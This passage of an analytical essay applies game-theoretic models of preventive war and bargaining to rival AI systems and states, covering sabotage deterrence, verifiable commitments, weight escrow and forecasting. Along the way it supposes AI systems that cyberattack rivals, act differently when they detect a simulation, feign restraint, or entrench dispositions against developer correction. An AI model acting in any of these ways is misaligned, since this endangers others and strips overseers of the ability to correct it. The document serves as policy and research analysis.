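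| A better training method found in secret | Partly, by not looking for one | Almost nothing until the new system is at work |
| Its owners' decision to train a successor | No, unless they listen to it | Depends on how open the owners are |
| General progress in algorithms and hardware | No | Published research and prices |

Computing power suits the theory best, because it takes time to acquire and is hard to hide. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, writes that satellite images and other public sources can reveal the capacity of a rival's data centres, but that the rival's algorithms and what its systems can do are much harder to determine from a distance. That will get harder still if developers keep their best models to themselves for longer. He suggests that a few spies inside the rival's leading project could provide this information, although learning more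 about a rival's AI might also make a country more worried and so more likely to attack.

General progress in algorithms is closer to the economic growth in Fearon's model. It need not shift power if it helps both systems equally, but it does when one side can make better use of it, for example because that side has three times as many chips on which to run an improved method. The stronger system cannot prevent others from publishing the method. It could promise not to use it, but its rival would then have to check what is running on those chips, which is what outsiders see least well.

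A company may also train a stronger successor whatever its present AI system wants. Threatening that system would not influence the decision unless the company knew of the threat and cared about what it stood to lose. Rivals may still ignore the distinction between a system and its owner. *Demonstrating Restraint* quotes research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind belongs to a private company. An AI system could likewise attack another system over a decision that the other system did not make and could not reverse.

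### Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

The best-known attempt to apply this logic, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", concerns states. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja defended it later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. States would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), by corrupting training runs or, at the extreme, bombing data centres. Despite its name, the scheme resembles Debs and Monteiro's model more than nuclear deterrence, because the attack would stop a build-up rather than avenge an earlier attack. States would therefore have to see the build-up in time, and in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could. He argues that chips and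 data centres are poor guides to progress when a new algorithm can matter as much, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 with a strong model that surprised American officials. Work spread over many laboratories is also hard to follow, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to react.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt their proposal. They also say that most projections put superintelligence months or years after AI research becomes fully automatic, which they treat as the main red line, leaving time to intervene. Their first answer seems right, because in the model, too, hidden build-ups cause attacks even when no one has announced a policy of sabotage. But it doesn't show that announcing such a policy helps while detection is poor. A threat too weak to stop secret projects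 mainly gives a rival a reason to hide its work more carefully.

The second answer depends on how quickly each side can see and act. The detection rate in the condition for peace is the chance that the deterrer notices the investment before the new strength arrives. If it would eventually discover 95 per cent of build-ups, but only four-fifths of those in time to attack, its effective detection rate is 76 per cent, below the 83 per cent needed in the example. A data centre under construction gives long warning, but an improved training method that a system can apply to machines it already has may give almost none.

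False alarms cause a different problem. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. Debs and Monteiro's condition for complete peace does not allow for such errors. If no target ever built, every alarm would be false, the deterrer would have no reason to act on one, and building would become worthwhile again. Some building must therefore occur for the threat to remain believable. The effect can be small. With the same payoffs as before, a 95 per cent detection rate and a false alarm in 2 per cent of the cases where the target is not building, the target builds about 4 per cent of the time. The deterrer attacks about 5 per cent of the time, and a third of its attacks are mistakes.

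### Whether the threat is believable

A threat deters only if the target believes that the deterrer would rather carry it out, when the moment comes, than live with a stronger rival. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published in early 2026, Mazarr thinks the sabotage proposal fails this test. He argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. He also expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps, with no obvious point at which to attack, and fears that this would lead each side to watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia".

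*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, applies a more general test, under which a deterrer must communicate a clear red line and credibly commit to punishing anyone who crosses it. It concludes that the proposal does not yet meet these conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying the threshold, and no rival has tested it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a state knows when it is trying to shut down another country's power grid, while AI developers may not know which of many useful improvements to their system a rival would treat as crossing the line.

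AI systems might find it easier or harder than states do to make credible threats. If a rival ran in a few large data centres, destroying them would stop its growth, and an attacker that could do this by cyberattack might lose very little. A rival with copies in many places could survive the attack and retaliate. The sabotage proposal needs conditions between these two. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an agenda for research on AI policy, notes that security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a system, yet weak enough for other countries to watch its progress and interfere. A system that is free to improve its own defences has little reason to keep them that weak.

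Some of the 2026 replies propose giving up the threat altogether. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that both hide, disperse and defend their computing infrastructure to make it harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour resilience over attempts to slow a rival down. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, these measures raise the cost of a preventive war, $c$. If $c$ exceeds 0.3 in the example, no build-up is worth attacking, and visibility no longer matters. But the deterrer must then accept that its rival will grow stronger. Hiding computers also makes a build-up harder to see, so if the measures raise $c$ but not far enough, the rivals could end up with poor visibility while an attack is still worthwhile.

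### Whether the rising side would stop

Even a believable threat fails if stopping would leave the target no better off than carrying on. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, restates the argument for sabotage as three claims, with China as the deterrer: China expects a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, China acts to prevent this, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The third claim does not follow from the first two. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a country loses much the same thing by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged.

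In the model, deterrence is very sensitive to detection when stopping and being caught leave the target equally badly off, because only the wasted cost of building then counts against trying. If that cost is small, even a slight chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. AI development can also pay for itself before it changes the balance of power, since the same computers can do profitable work. The cost of building, $k$, could then be negative, and a target might build even if it were certain that its rival would detect it. To deter the target, the rival would have to threaten damage well beyond the loss of the project, and such a threat is more dangerous to carry out and perhaps harder to believe.

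Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be useful even against a country determined to continue. Repeated interference would force it to spend more on security and less on research, and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. That would slow a shift in power without preventing it. The delay may still be useful, because a side that expects to catch up soon has less to fear from a temporary disadvantage. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it. In that case, attacking American laboratories would destroy work China hoped to use. A declining AI system might refrain from attacking for the same reason, provided its rival's advances were easy to copy and it expected to survive until it had copied them.

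A system finds it harder to stop building when it has other rivals. Suppose three AI systems are growing and the first warns the second not to build. If the second obeys, the third may overtake it and leave it as a declining side. Whether the second should obey depends on whether the first can see and deter the third too, or whether all three can agree on a limit.

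## The view that a foreseen shift can be bargained away

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a rising side holds back because it fears an attack. It may also hold back because a deal rewards it for doing so. Fearon remarked that a rising side can gain by transferring some of the sources of its future strength, but he did not prove this or look closely at when it might fail. Chadefaux proves it and examines when it might fail. He concludes that a shift in power between two sides cannot explain a war by itself, because they could have bargained over the shift.

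### Bargaining over strength

In Chadefaux's model, two sides divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The rising side makes an offer at the start of each period, and the declining side accepts it or fights. He begins with the usual version, in which they can bargain only over the prize. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning a war rises from 0.3 in the first period to 0.7 in the second, each side loses 0.2 if they fight, and both periods count equally. The winner of a war in the first period takes the prize in both, so attacking then is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2 to the declining side. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first period and 1 − 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.1 in the second, which adds up to only 1.1, so it attacks.

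He then lets the sides bargain over the resources that decide who would win. An offer now covers how to divide the prize in this period and how to divide those resources until the next. Every equilibrium of this version is peaceful, however large the shift would otherwise have been. His proof relies on an offer the rising side can always make, which is to leave the resources as they are and take a share of the prize equal to its present chance of winning. The declining side does at least as well by accepting this as by fighting, and the rising side does better, since both avoid the losses of a war.

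They could also make deals that don't freeze the balance. With the numbers above, each of the following limits on growth would leave the declining side no worse off than attacking.

| Rising side's agreed later chance of winning | Its share of the prize now | Its share later | Rising side's total | Declining side's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
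| 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.70 (no limit) | war | war | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The rising side does twice as well under any of these deals as in a war. It can even keep most of its growth if it hands over the whole prize in the first period. Its chance of winning can then rise to 0.6, and it needs to forgo only the last step to 0.7.

The rising side will demand as much next year as its strength allows, even if it promises now to demand less. Scrapping a battleship this year works because it reduces the strength the rising side will have then.

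The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that power shifts only when the sides agree to move resources, which means they can always freeze it. If one side's economy grew faster on its own, that side would have to hand over something new in every period to prevent a shift. Chadefaux accepts that China, for example, might refuse to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. The model also assumes that each side can see what the other has given up and that neither can secretly take it back.

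States have made bargains like this. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers when the United States was set to overtake Britain at sea, and it required the destruction of 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put French and German coal and steel under a common authority that could fine members but had no force to compel them. It improved security mostly by providing early warning. Germany's economy could grow, but Germany would have struggled to turn that growth into weapons without France noticing.

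Such deals can keep the peace between the parties but ruin someone else. When Russian victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria, Russia and Austria restored the balance by taking territory from Poland. Deals can also come too late. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered his troops ten kilometres back from the German border. General Joffre reversed the order, and France was at war within days.

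We can't tell from this how many wars such bargains have prevented. Chadefaux thinks the historical record understates their number, because states that expect resistance often limit their own growth without any formal negotiation. In the eighteenth century the French foreign minister Choiseul held his rebuilt navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's for this reason. The argument is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a peaceful period can count as evidence for the theory whether or not anyone bargained.

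### Where such bargains break down

Some sources of strength cannot be handed over. An army cannot give away its experience, and an AI system cannot make itself or its rival forget a better training method. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because such assets are of little use without material ones. He suggests treating power as the product $M^{a} I^{1-a}$, where $M$ is material resources and $I$ is immaterial ones. If the two matter equally ($a = 1/2$), a system whose algorithms became four times as effective could cancel the gain by giving up three-quarters of its chips. That would be a large concession, and the rival could ask for it only if it knew about the improvement.

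Some sources of strength also cannot be given up in part. A state that gives up its only nuclear weapon may concede so much that it becomes the declining side, but if it keeps the weapon, it concedes too little. An AI system that had found one reliable way into its rival's data centres would be in a similar position.

Bargaining is harder when the prize is itself a source of power, as money, territory and computing power usually are. Fearon showed in a later paper that two equally patient sides can still avoid war, because the rising side concedes a lot now and recovers it as it grows. Chadefaux finds that this can fail when the rising side is less patient. The declining side will demand a large share now to protect its future power, and the rising side will refuse because it cares mainly about the present. This could be a serious problem for AI systems, because a rising system that expects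 its developers to replace it within months may see little point in making concessions now for peace next year, unless it cares about what happens after it is replaced.

Third parties can also make a bargain harder to reach. Suppose a rising system has to reassure a declining rival while bargaining with a third system over something else. Any bargaining chips it gives up weaken it against both. If it has more to lose to the third system, it may prefer to fight the declining rival, even with complete information. Each additional rival makes a concession more damaging. Chadefaux proves this only for a simple game without alliances, and alliances might change the result.

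His last exception is domestic politics. In 1930 an assassin tried to kill the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a naval agreement that the army and many right-wing politicians regarded as treason. Leaders also lose office, and their successors may undo the bargain. The people who own or train an AI system could overrule its bargains in much the same way.

### What programs can promise each other

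In Chadefaux's account, the rising side has to give up strength because others can't rely on its promises. If it could bind itself not to use that strength, it could keep it. AI systems might be better than governments at binding themselves because they are computer programs, and others can read the instructions a program follows.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers two players who submit programs to act for them in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each program can read the other before it acts. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect, leaving the player who switched with at most the payoff for mutual defection, which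 is lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz extends the idea to all games with a finite number of strategies. In these games, programs can sustain any outcome the players could produce together, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others did their worst.

Promises that depend on each other can easily become circular. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that each advertise a price 50 dollars below the other's, which no pair of prices can satisfy. They avoid this circularity by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on its eventual action. In one example, a divorcing couple can each hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Flexible lawyers cooperate only with other flexible lawyers, and the lawyers know each other's types, so each spouse does well to hire a flexible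 one.

The same devices can carry out a joint lottery. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which two players get 2 each if they fight. If one gives way, it gets nothing and the other gets 10. A fair lottery over who gives way is worth 5 to each on average. A player that had bound itself to the result beforehand could not fight after losing, so even a prize that cannot be divided need not cause a war.

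If the two sides in the example have this ability, and the shift from 0.3 to 0.7 stays the same, each can submit a program that controls its conduct in both periods. The rising side's program takes 0.35 of the prize in each period, provided the declining side has submitted the agreed program. The declining side's program keeps the peace if the rising side has submitted the agreed program, and otherwise attacks immediately.

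The declining side gets 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.3 by keeping to the deal, compared with 1.2 by attacking. The rising side gets 0.7, but only 0.4 if it submits any other program. In the second period its new strength would allow it to demand 0.9, but its program rules that out. The shift still happens in full, and the declining side no longer has a motive to attack.

This assumes that the programs the sides show each other are the ones that run. In Tennenholtz's setting a shared computer runs both programs, so there is little reason to doubt this. Two AI systems on their own machines would each have to prove that they were running the program they had shown.

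Text matching is also brittle, because systems from different developers would never have identical code and a difference of one character could start a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, build on a more tolerant program devised by Caspar Oesterheld. It simulates the other program and copies what it does, but sometimes cooperates without running the simulation, because two such programs would otherwise simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that, without a shared source of random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

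### Showing the code without giving away secrets

A system that lets its rival read its code may reveal much more than its promises. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the problem with two countries on the verge of war. One has a strong army but also a weak point in one of two places. Its rival does not know which place and won't risk a sneak attack on a guess. Inspectors could confirm that the army is strong, which would make a deal possible, but they would also find the weak point. The country may therefore keep them out and end up in a war that disclosure could have prevented.

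DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side commit to a rule about what it will reveal as well as what it will do. The first country would admit inspectors only if its rival had already bound itself to open up in return and to carry out the deal, which includes leaving the weak point alone. A rival that had made any other commitment would learn nothing and face punishment. In their model, these commitments make every efficient outcome possible in equilibrium. For two AI systems, the weak point might be a security flaw that anyone reading the code would find.

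A rival has to read a system's code to find out what the system has committed to, which could expose its secrets. One remedy is to keep the part of the code that governs strategy separate from the part that holds secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest letting copies of the two systems inspect each other inside a secure box, from which they cannot act on the outside world. The copies report what each system has committed to do and reveal, and if either tries to send out anything more, the box deletes everything inside it. Both systems have to trust the box, but they do not need a referee.

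Their tolerant program sometimes cooperates without checking, which leaves some room for cheating. If it skips the check 1 per cent of the time, a cheater can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game. They describe the scheme as an ideal to work towards, and wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the transparency or the ability to commit that it requires.

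### Handing the treaty to someone else

Two systems that can't read each other well enough might build a third that both trust. They would first agree on the terms it would enforce. They would then choose the training data and method together, train the new system on machines that both could watch, and test it separately. Finally, they would give it control of enough computing power or weaponry to stop either from breaking the deal. The declining side would then not have to rely on its rival's promise, because the rival could no longer profit from breaking it.

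Either builder could try to hide a loyalty to itself in the training data, and the other might not find it. The handover is dangerous too, since a builder might seize the new system before it was strong enough to resist. Transferring control in small steps would help, because neither side would gain much by cheating at any one step.

Joint custody is a less drastic option. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and nobody can run the model without them. The rising side could encrypt the weights of its next model and split the key with its rival, so that the model would run only if both sides consented. The two sides would then control the shift jointly and could keep the balance of power as it was, as in Chadefaux's proof.

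The rival would have to be sure that nobody had kept an unencrypted copy, so custody would probably have to start before training did. The rival would also gain a veto over everything the model could do, including work unrelated to war. A rising side would be reluctant to grant a veto that broad, and limiting it to military uses would require someone to distinguish those from other uses.

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers a form of escrow for states. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. To keep the chips, the United States would have to attack the host at the same time as its victim. In the two-period example, the rising side would gain 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55 by breaking its promise in the second period, so what it stood to lose would have to be worth more than 0.55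 to it. The escrow would also have to keep its value, because a system that had become far richer might care little about losing a deposit that looks enormous today.

Another proposal would automatically lock an attacker's own data centres or weapons once sensors detected that it had struck first. That removes the need for a host. But a rival that could fake the signal could disable the other side whenever it liked, and a heavier penalty would give each side more to fear from a false alarm.

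### Predicting that a rival will keep its word

Perhaps the declining side would need no device if it could see that the rising side would keep its promises. In Fearon's model, the rising side breaks a promise whenever it benefits from doing so, but an AI system could have values that made breaking promises unattractive. If the declining side had a good model of those values, it would know this, and could forecast how the rising side would use its strength as well as how strong it would become.

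The prediction of restraint would not have to be certain. In the example from Powell's model, with a shift of 0.4 and very patient sides, attacking was worth 0.56 per period to the declining side. Waiting was worth 0.44 if its rival used all its new strength, and 0.65 if its rival kept to a more generous division. The declining side would wait if it thought the chance of lasting restraint was at least 57 per cent (0.12/0.21).

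A system that wants to dominate its rival later has an incentive to look restrained now. *Demonstrating Restraint* includes a simple model of this problem, in which a state is either restrained or aggressive and only the state itself knows which. Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't help, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war and will therefore spend just as much. Only a penalty for breaking its promise of restraint can deter an aggressive state, and the penalty must be at least as large as its gain from domination.

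Reading a rival's values directly might avoid this problem, but testing its behaviour may not. DiGiovanni and Clifton encountered this difficulty when designing their program. A program that could detect that it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game, so they prevented theirs from detecting how many layers of simulation it was in. It would be much harder to hide from an AI system whether it had really become strong enough to win. Its behaviour while weak may also be a poor guide to how it would act with overwhelming power, which neither it nor its rival has ever observed.

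Even an accurate reading of a model can go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo training that makes it refuse certain requests. A rival that had judged the original model correctly would therefore have to know that nobody had altered it since. It would also have to rule out a second, undisclosed system, which could mean tracking most of the other side's large computers.

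A promise is probably harder to sustain when successors replace the system that made it. Suppose each new generation of a system has a 95 per cent chance of honouring its predecessor's promise. The chance that the promise still holds is then 86 per cent after three generations and about 60 per cent after ten. A declining side that expects to catch up soon may accept those odds, but one that cares about the distant future as much as the present would not, because the promise would almost certainly fail eventually.

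A system could refuse to help build any successor that did not carry the same guarantee. If each generation kept that rule, the promise would pass from each system to the next. *Demonstrating Restraint* says it is doubtful that anyone knows how to make a disposition last through so many rounds of training, and warns that doing so could be dangerous. Developers would be less able to correct a system whose goals had turned out badly, and the same technique could make harmful principles permanent.

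### Whether the bargain comes in time

A stronger version of the bargaining view holds that AI will end armed rivalry altogether. One side may outgrow all the others. But if no side can be sure of winning, each would gain by giving up its independent means of fighting in return for a guaranteed share of the future. States have rarely made such a deal because no one could enforce it, though the American states came close when they handed their military power to a federal government. AI systems that controlled weapons and followed fixed rules could enforce the deal between rivals that would never trust a human institution to do so.

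On this argument, the rivals could begin with a small agreement. If it worked, it would make larger ones easier, until nobody had the force left to fight. The rivals could also accept imperfect checks, as long as the deal was clearly better than war or falling hopelessly behind. The deal could be unfair, because the shares would reflect each side's strength at signing, and a ruler with bad aims could make them permanent.

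The argument shows why rivals would want such a deal more as the stakes rose. But higher stakes also make it more tempting to strike before the deal is ready, so it matters whether ways of making agreements improve faster than ways of winning a war.

Clifton and his co-authors, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, give reasons to doubt that AI systems will be able to bargain away a foreseen shift in power. Their most basic worry is that AI systems may be able to do great damage before they can make binding commitments. Suppose two systems expect to be able to bind themselves in two years, but one will pull far ahead after the first year. The declining side would be willing to sign a treaty in two years, but by then the terms would reflect its weakness. It therefore has the same motive to attack as if binding commitments would never be possible, unless the rising side can limit its growth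 for a year by some cruder method, such as handing over chips.

Systems too opaque to make credible promises could build more transparent successors, but that takes time, and in a race the side that pauses to do this may fall behind. Both sides might be willing to pause together, but each would have to trust the other not to keep working in secret, and they want transparent successors because they lack that trust.

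Checking a commitment also takes computing power. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by using only loop-free programs, which always finish. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme, the number of simulations can grow exponentially with each layer, so the scheme needs a special rule to end them all. Large neural networks are much harder to analyse than either kind of program. The declining system would also have to do the checking, even though its rival will soon be more capable and may already be too complicated for it to understand.

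Clifton and his co-authors also warn that being somewhat better at making commitments can be worse than being unable to make them. A system that can bind itself to a peaceful division can probably also bind itself to a threat. In the example of a prize worth 100, any division that gave the stronger side between 50 and 70 was better for both sides than war. If each side can commit to a minimum demand but cannot yet make that minimum depend on the other's, the stronger side may insist on 68 and the weaker on 48. Either demand would have been acceptable alone, but together they come to 116, and neither side can back down.

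## What greater accuracy does to the chance of attack

A forecast can become more accurate without predicting a larger shift in power. A side that vaguely expects its rival to grow somewhat stronger may learn that the rival will soon be overwhelmingly strong, or that it will hardly grow at all. The effect on the risk of war is easiest to see when neither side can stop the shift, share the new power or make a binding promise about it. Foresight looked most dangerous in that setting.

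### One expectation or several

In the running example, war destroys a fifth of the prize, the rising side starts with a 0.3 chance of winning, and a very patient declining side attacks if it expects a shift of more than 0.25. Suppose the rising side is trying out a new training method. If the method works, the rising side's chance of winning will go up by 0.4, and it will then be too late to attack. If it fails, nothing will change. Both sides know that success and failure are equally likely.

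Attacking now is worth 0.56 per period to the declining side. Waiting is worth 0.44 per period if the method works and 0.76 if it fails, or 0.60 on average, so without a forecast the declining side does not attack. If both sides know beforehand whether the method will work, the declining side attacks whenever the method is going to work, which is half the time.

Now suppose the method has a 75 per cent chance of working. Waiting is worth only 0.52 on average, so without a forecast the declining side always attacks, even though its rival would have stayed weak in one case out of four. A perfect forecast prevents those needless attacks and lowers the chance of war to 75 per cent.

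This calculation follows from Powell's condition, though he does not make it. The declining side's payoff from waiting falls linearly as the shift gets larger. If that side is risk-neutral, caring only about average payoffs, it therefore needs to know only the average shift. That average is 0.2 when the method has an even chance and 0.3 when it has a 75 per cent chance, and the threshold lies between them. A forecast replaces this single average with one for each prediction the forecaster might make. The mean of these averages, weighted by how often each prediction comes up, must equal the original average.

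If the original average is below 0.25, there is no attack without a forecast, so a forecast can only add to the risk. If the average is above 0.25, an attack is certain without a forecast, so a forecast can only reduce the risk. With a perfect forecast, the chance of attack is the chance that the true shift exceeds 0.25. Forecasts can therefore make an attack more likely when rivals think a large shift is possible but unlikely, and less likely when they already expect one.

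Real forecasts are informative but imperfect. The table shows what happens if the forecaster is right equally often whether or not the method will work. An attack counts as mistaken if the rival would not have grown.

| Chance that the forecast is right | Attacks if the method has a 50% chance | Share of these that are mistaken | Attacks if the method has a 75% chance | Share of these that are mistaken |
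|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (a coin toss) | 0 | – | 100% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 0 | – | 100% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 30% | 60% | 13% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 20% | 65% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 10% | 70% | 4% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 0 | 75% | 0 |

A slightly informative forecast changes nothing, because the declining side would do the same whatever the forecaster predicted. Once the forecast is good enough to act on, the chance of attack jumps. If the rival has an even chance of growing, further accuracy only shifts attacks towards rivals that really are about to grow. If the chance is 75 per cent, further accuracy makes attacks even more common, because a better forecaster gives fewer false all-clears.

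The kind of error also matters, because a forecast that raises false alarms can lead to war more often than either ignorance or perfect foresight. Suppose the method has an even chance of success, and the forecaster spots every success but also raises a false alarm in half of the other cases. An alarm then means a two-thirds chance of growth and an expected shift of 0.27, which is just enough to provoke an attack. War occurs 75 per cent of the time, compared with never under ignorance and half the time under perfect foresight.

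The declining side always wants the forecast. When the method has an even chance, a perfect forecast raises the declining side's expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.66 and cuts the rising side's from 0.40 to 0.24. Together they lose 0.10, which is the average waste from the additional wars. So a rising side has good reason to hide its prospects, and even to avoid learning them if its rival can read whatever it learns.

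These results assume that both sides share the forecast and that the forecast doesn't affect how fast the rival grows. They also assume indifference to risk. A cautious declining side would dislike the uncertainty of peace, but in this example it would dislike war more, because losing would leave it with nothing. It would therefore attack only if it expected a larger shift in power, and the same reasoning would apply around that higher threshold.

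### When chance decides who will be strong

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, proves a general result about random shifts. He models bargaining as a stochastic game, in which chance helps to decide what situation the two sides will face next. Both know the present situation and the odds of each possible successor, but not which one will come. With $M_R(t)$ and $M_D(t)$ again standing for what the rising and declining sides can get by force, and $B$ for everything there is to divide, his condition becomes

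$$\delta E[M_R(t+1)] - M_R(t) > B - [M_R(t) + M_D(t)].$$

The inequality differs from the version with a known shift only in the $E$, which means the average over what might happen next, given what both sides know now. If every peaceful path reaches a point where the inequality holds, no equilibrium is peaceful. In the running example, this happens once the method's chance of working passes 0.25/0.4, or 62.5 per cent. The condition is sufficient for conflict, but Powell does not show that peace follows whenever the condition fails.

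War can therefore be certain even when nobody knows how power will shift. One of Powell's examples is Fearon's model of secessionist civil war, in which the government is usually strong but occasionally weak, and everyone can see which it is. When the government is weak, the rebels fight, because it can't pay them enough in one year to buy them off and will probably be strong enough to stop paying the next year. A reliable forecast that the government would stay weak for another year would give the rebels less reason to fight this year.

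Another of his examples, Rui de Figueiredo's research on American parties that make their policies hard to reverse, seems to count against predictability. Earlier writers expected parties to do this when very unsure who would hold power next, but de Figueiredo finds that weak parties, which can be fairly sure of losing office, are the most likely to do it. But weak parties also expect to lose more on average, so the evidence doesn't separate the effect of certainty from the effect of a larger expected shift.

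The study closest to the question is *Peaceful Uncertainty*, which drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift. In its model, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities and keep revising their estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than standard models predict, and a sudden window of opportunity is less dangerous than it looks. The study also finds support for the model in data on power shifts and wars between states.

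That fits the case where the new method has an even chance, in which rivals are unaware of the large shifts that would provoke an attack. It suggests that ignorance would protect rivals less if they could forecast much better than states do. But the comparison is between known shifts and estimated ones, so it doesn't show what a modest improvement in the estimates would do. It also doesn't rule out the opposite effect between rivals who start out too fearful.

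### Seeing further

Greater accuracy leaves the average expectation unchanged, but a longer forecast horizon can raise it because it includes more growth. Powell has suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war through his mechanism. But he compared the bargaining surplus with the growth in a single period, and Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) shows that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist for long enough.

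The running example shows how this can happen. A rising side can always wait $k$ periods and then fight, so any peaceful settlement must give it at least what that would be worth today. If $p_t$ is its chance of winning at time $t$ and $d$ is the fraction of the prize that war destroys, the declining side will not keep the peace if, for any $k$,

$$\delta^k p_{t+k} - p_t > \frac{d}{1-d}.$$

Suppose the rising side's chance of winning goes up by 0.05 in each of eight periods, from 0.3 to 0.7. Each step is a fifth of the 0.25 threshold. If $\delta$ is 0.98, the left side of the inequality first exceeds the threshold at the seventh period. A declining side therefore attacks at once if it can forecast seven periods ahead, but never attacks if it can forecast only six, however precise its forecasts are. A less patient side, with $\delta$ below about 0.97, would not attack even if it could forecast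 all eight.

Krainin also finds that the war may come after a delay. With $\delta$ at 0.98, the declining side gains by putting off its attack for one more period if its rival's strength will grow by no more than about 0.01 in that period. If growth starts very slowly and then speeds up, the war comes just before the fast growth begins, and to an outsider it would seem to come without warning.

A long forecast can lead a side to attack even if it shows that side ending up stronger than ever. Suppose its rival's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.5 next period and then drop to 0.2 for good. If the side is very patient and sees only one period ahead, it expects a tolerable shift of 0.2 and waits. If both sides can see the later drop, they know that the rival will do best to attack at its peak, before its steep decline. The first side could then expect only 0.40 from the war, compared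 with 0.56 if it attacks today, so it attacks today. In 1937, Hitler similarly forecast that Germany's strength would peak in 1943–45.

In this model, a longer forecast may postpone an attack, but it never removes a reason for one. This is partly because a side with a short forecast is assumed to expect the balance of power to stay fixed after the forecast ends. People often extend the present trend instead. A side that had expected its rival to keep growing forever might see less reason to attack if a longer forecast showed the growth levelling off.

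The declining side may also be able to wait for better information. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state with imperfect information about a rival's nuclear programme. If the two have no agreement, the state attacks only once the weapons seem imminent. Because the programme's progress and its discovery both depend partly on luck, the rival sometimes gets the bomb unexpectedly, and the state may attack a programme that was not close to success. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that better intelligence can have counterintuitive effects in this model, and that a policy meant to discourage one state from building weapons may encourage another.

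### What the sides learn once they are fighting

In theories of war based on private information, fighting usually leads to a settlement, because each side learns from battles how strong the other is and their expectations converge. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) models wars in which power is also shifting. It finds that resolving the uncertainty through fighting can then prolong the war, and that a settlement can become less likely the longer the fighting lasts.

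Suppose the declining side starts a limited war to get better terms, without knowing whether its rival's new method works. If it learns during the war that the method does work, better terms are no longer enough, because the rival will grow strong enough to overturn them. The declining side then has reason to fight until its rival can't recover. Wolford and his co-authors find that war aims expand in this way as a belligerent becomes more confident that its opponent will grow unacceptably strong. An AI system that broke into a rival's computers to spoil one training run might find plans for a much more powerful system and decide that spoiling the run was not enough.

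They expect the familiar pattern, in which learning ends wars, only when power is not shifting. So the hope that a war between two well-informed AI systems would at least be short depends on their having learned about each other's present strength. It doesn't hold if they have learned that one of them will soon be far ahead.

### Forecasts that only one side has

If only the declining side knows whether the new method will work, it attacks in the same cases as before, but its rival gets no warning. The cases are the same because the decision to attack depends on what the declining side expects, not on what the rival knows.

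If only the rising side knows whether its method will work, the declining side must decide based on the average outcome. It waits if the method has a 50 per cent chance of working and attacks if the chance is 75 per cent. In the second case, it will sometimes attack a rival that already knows the method will fail. This is Fearon's problem of private information, except that the information concerns future strength.

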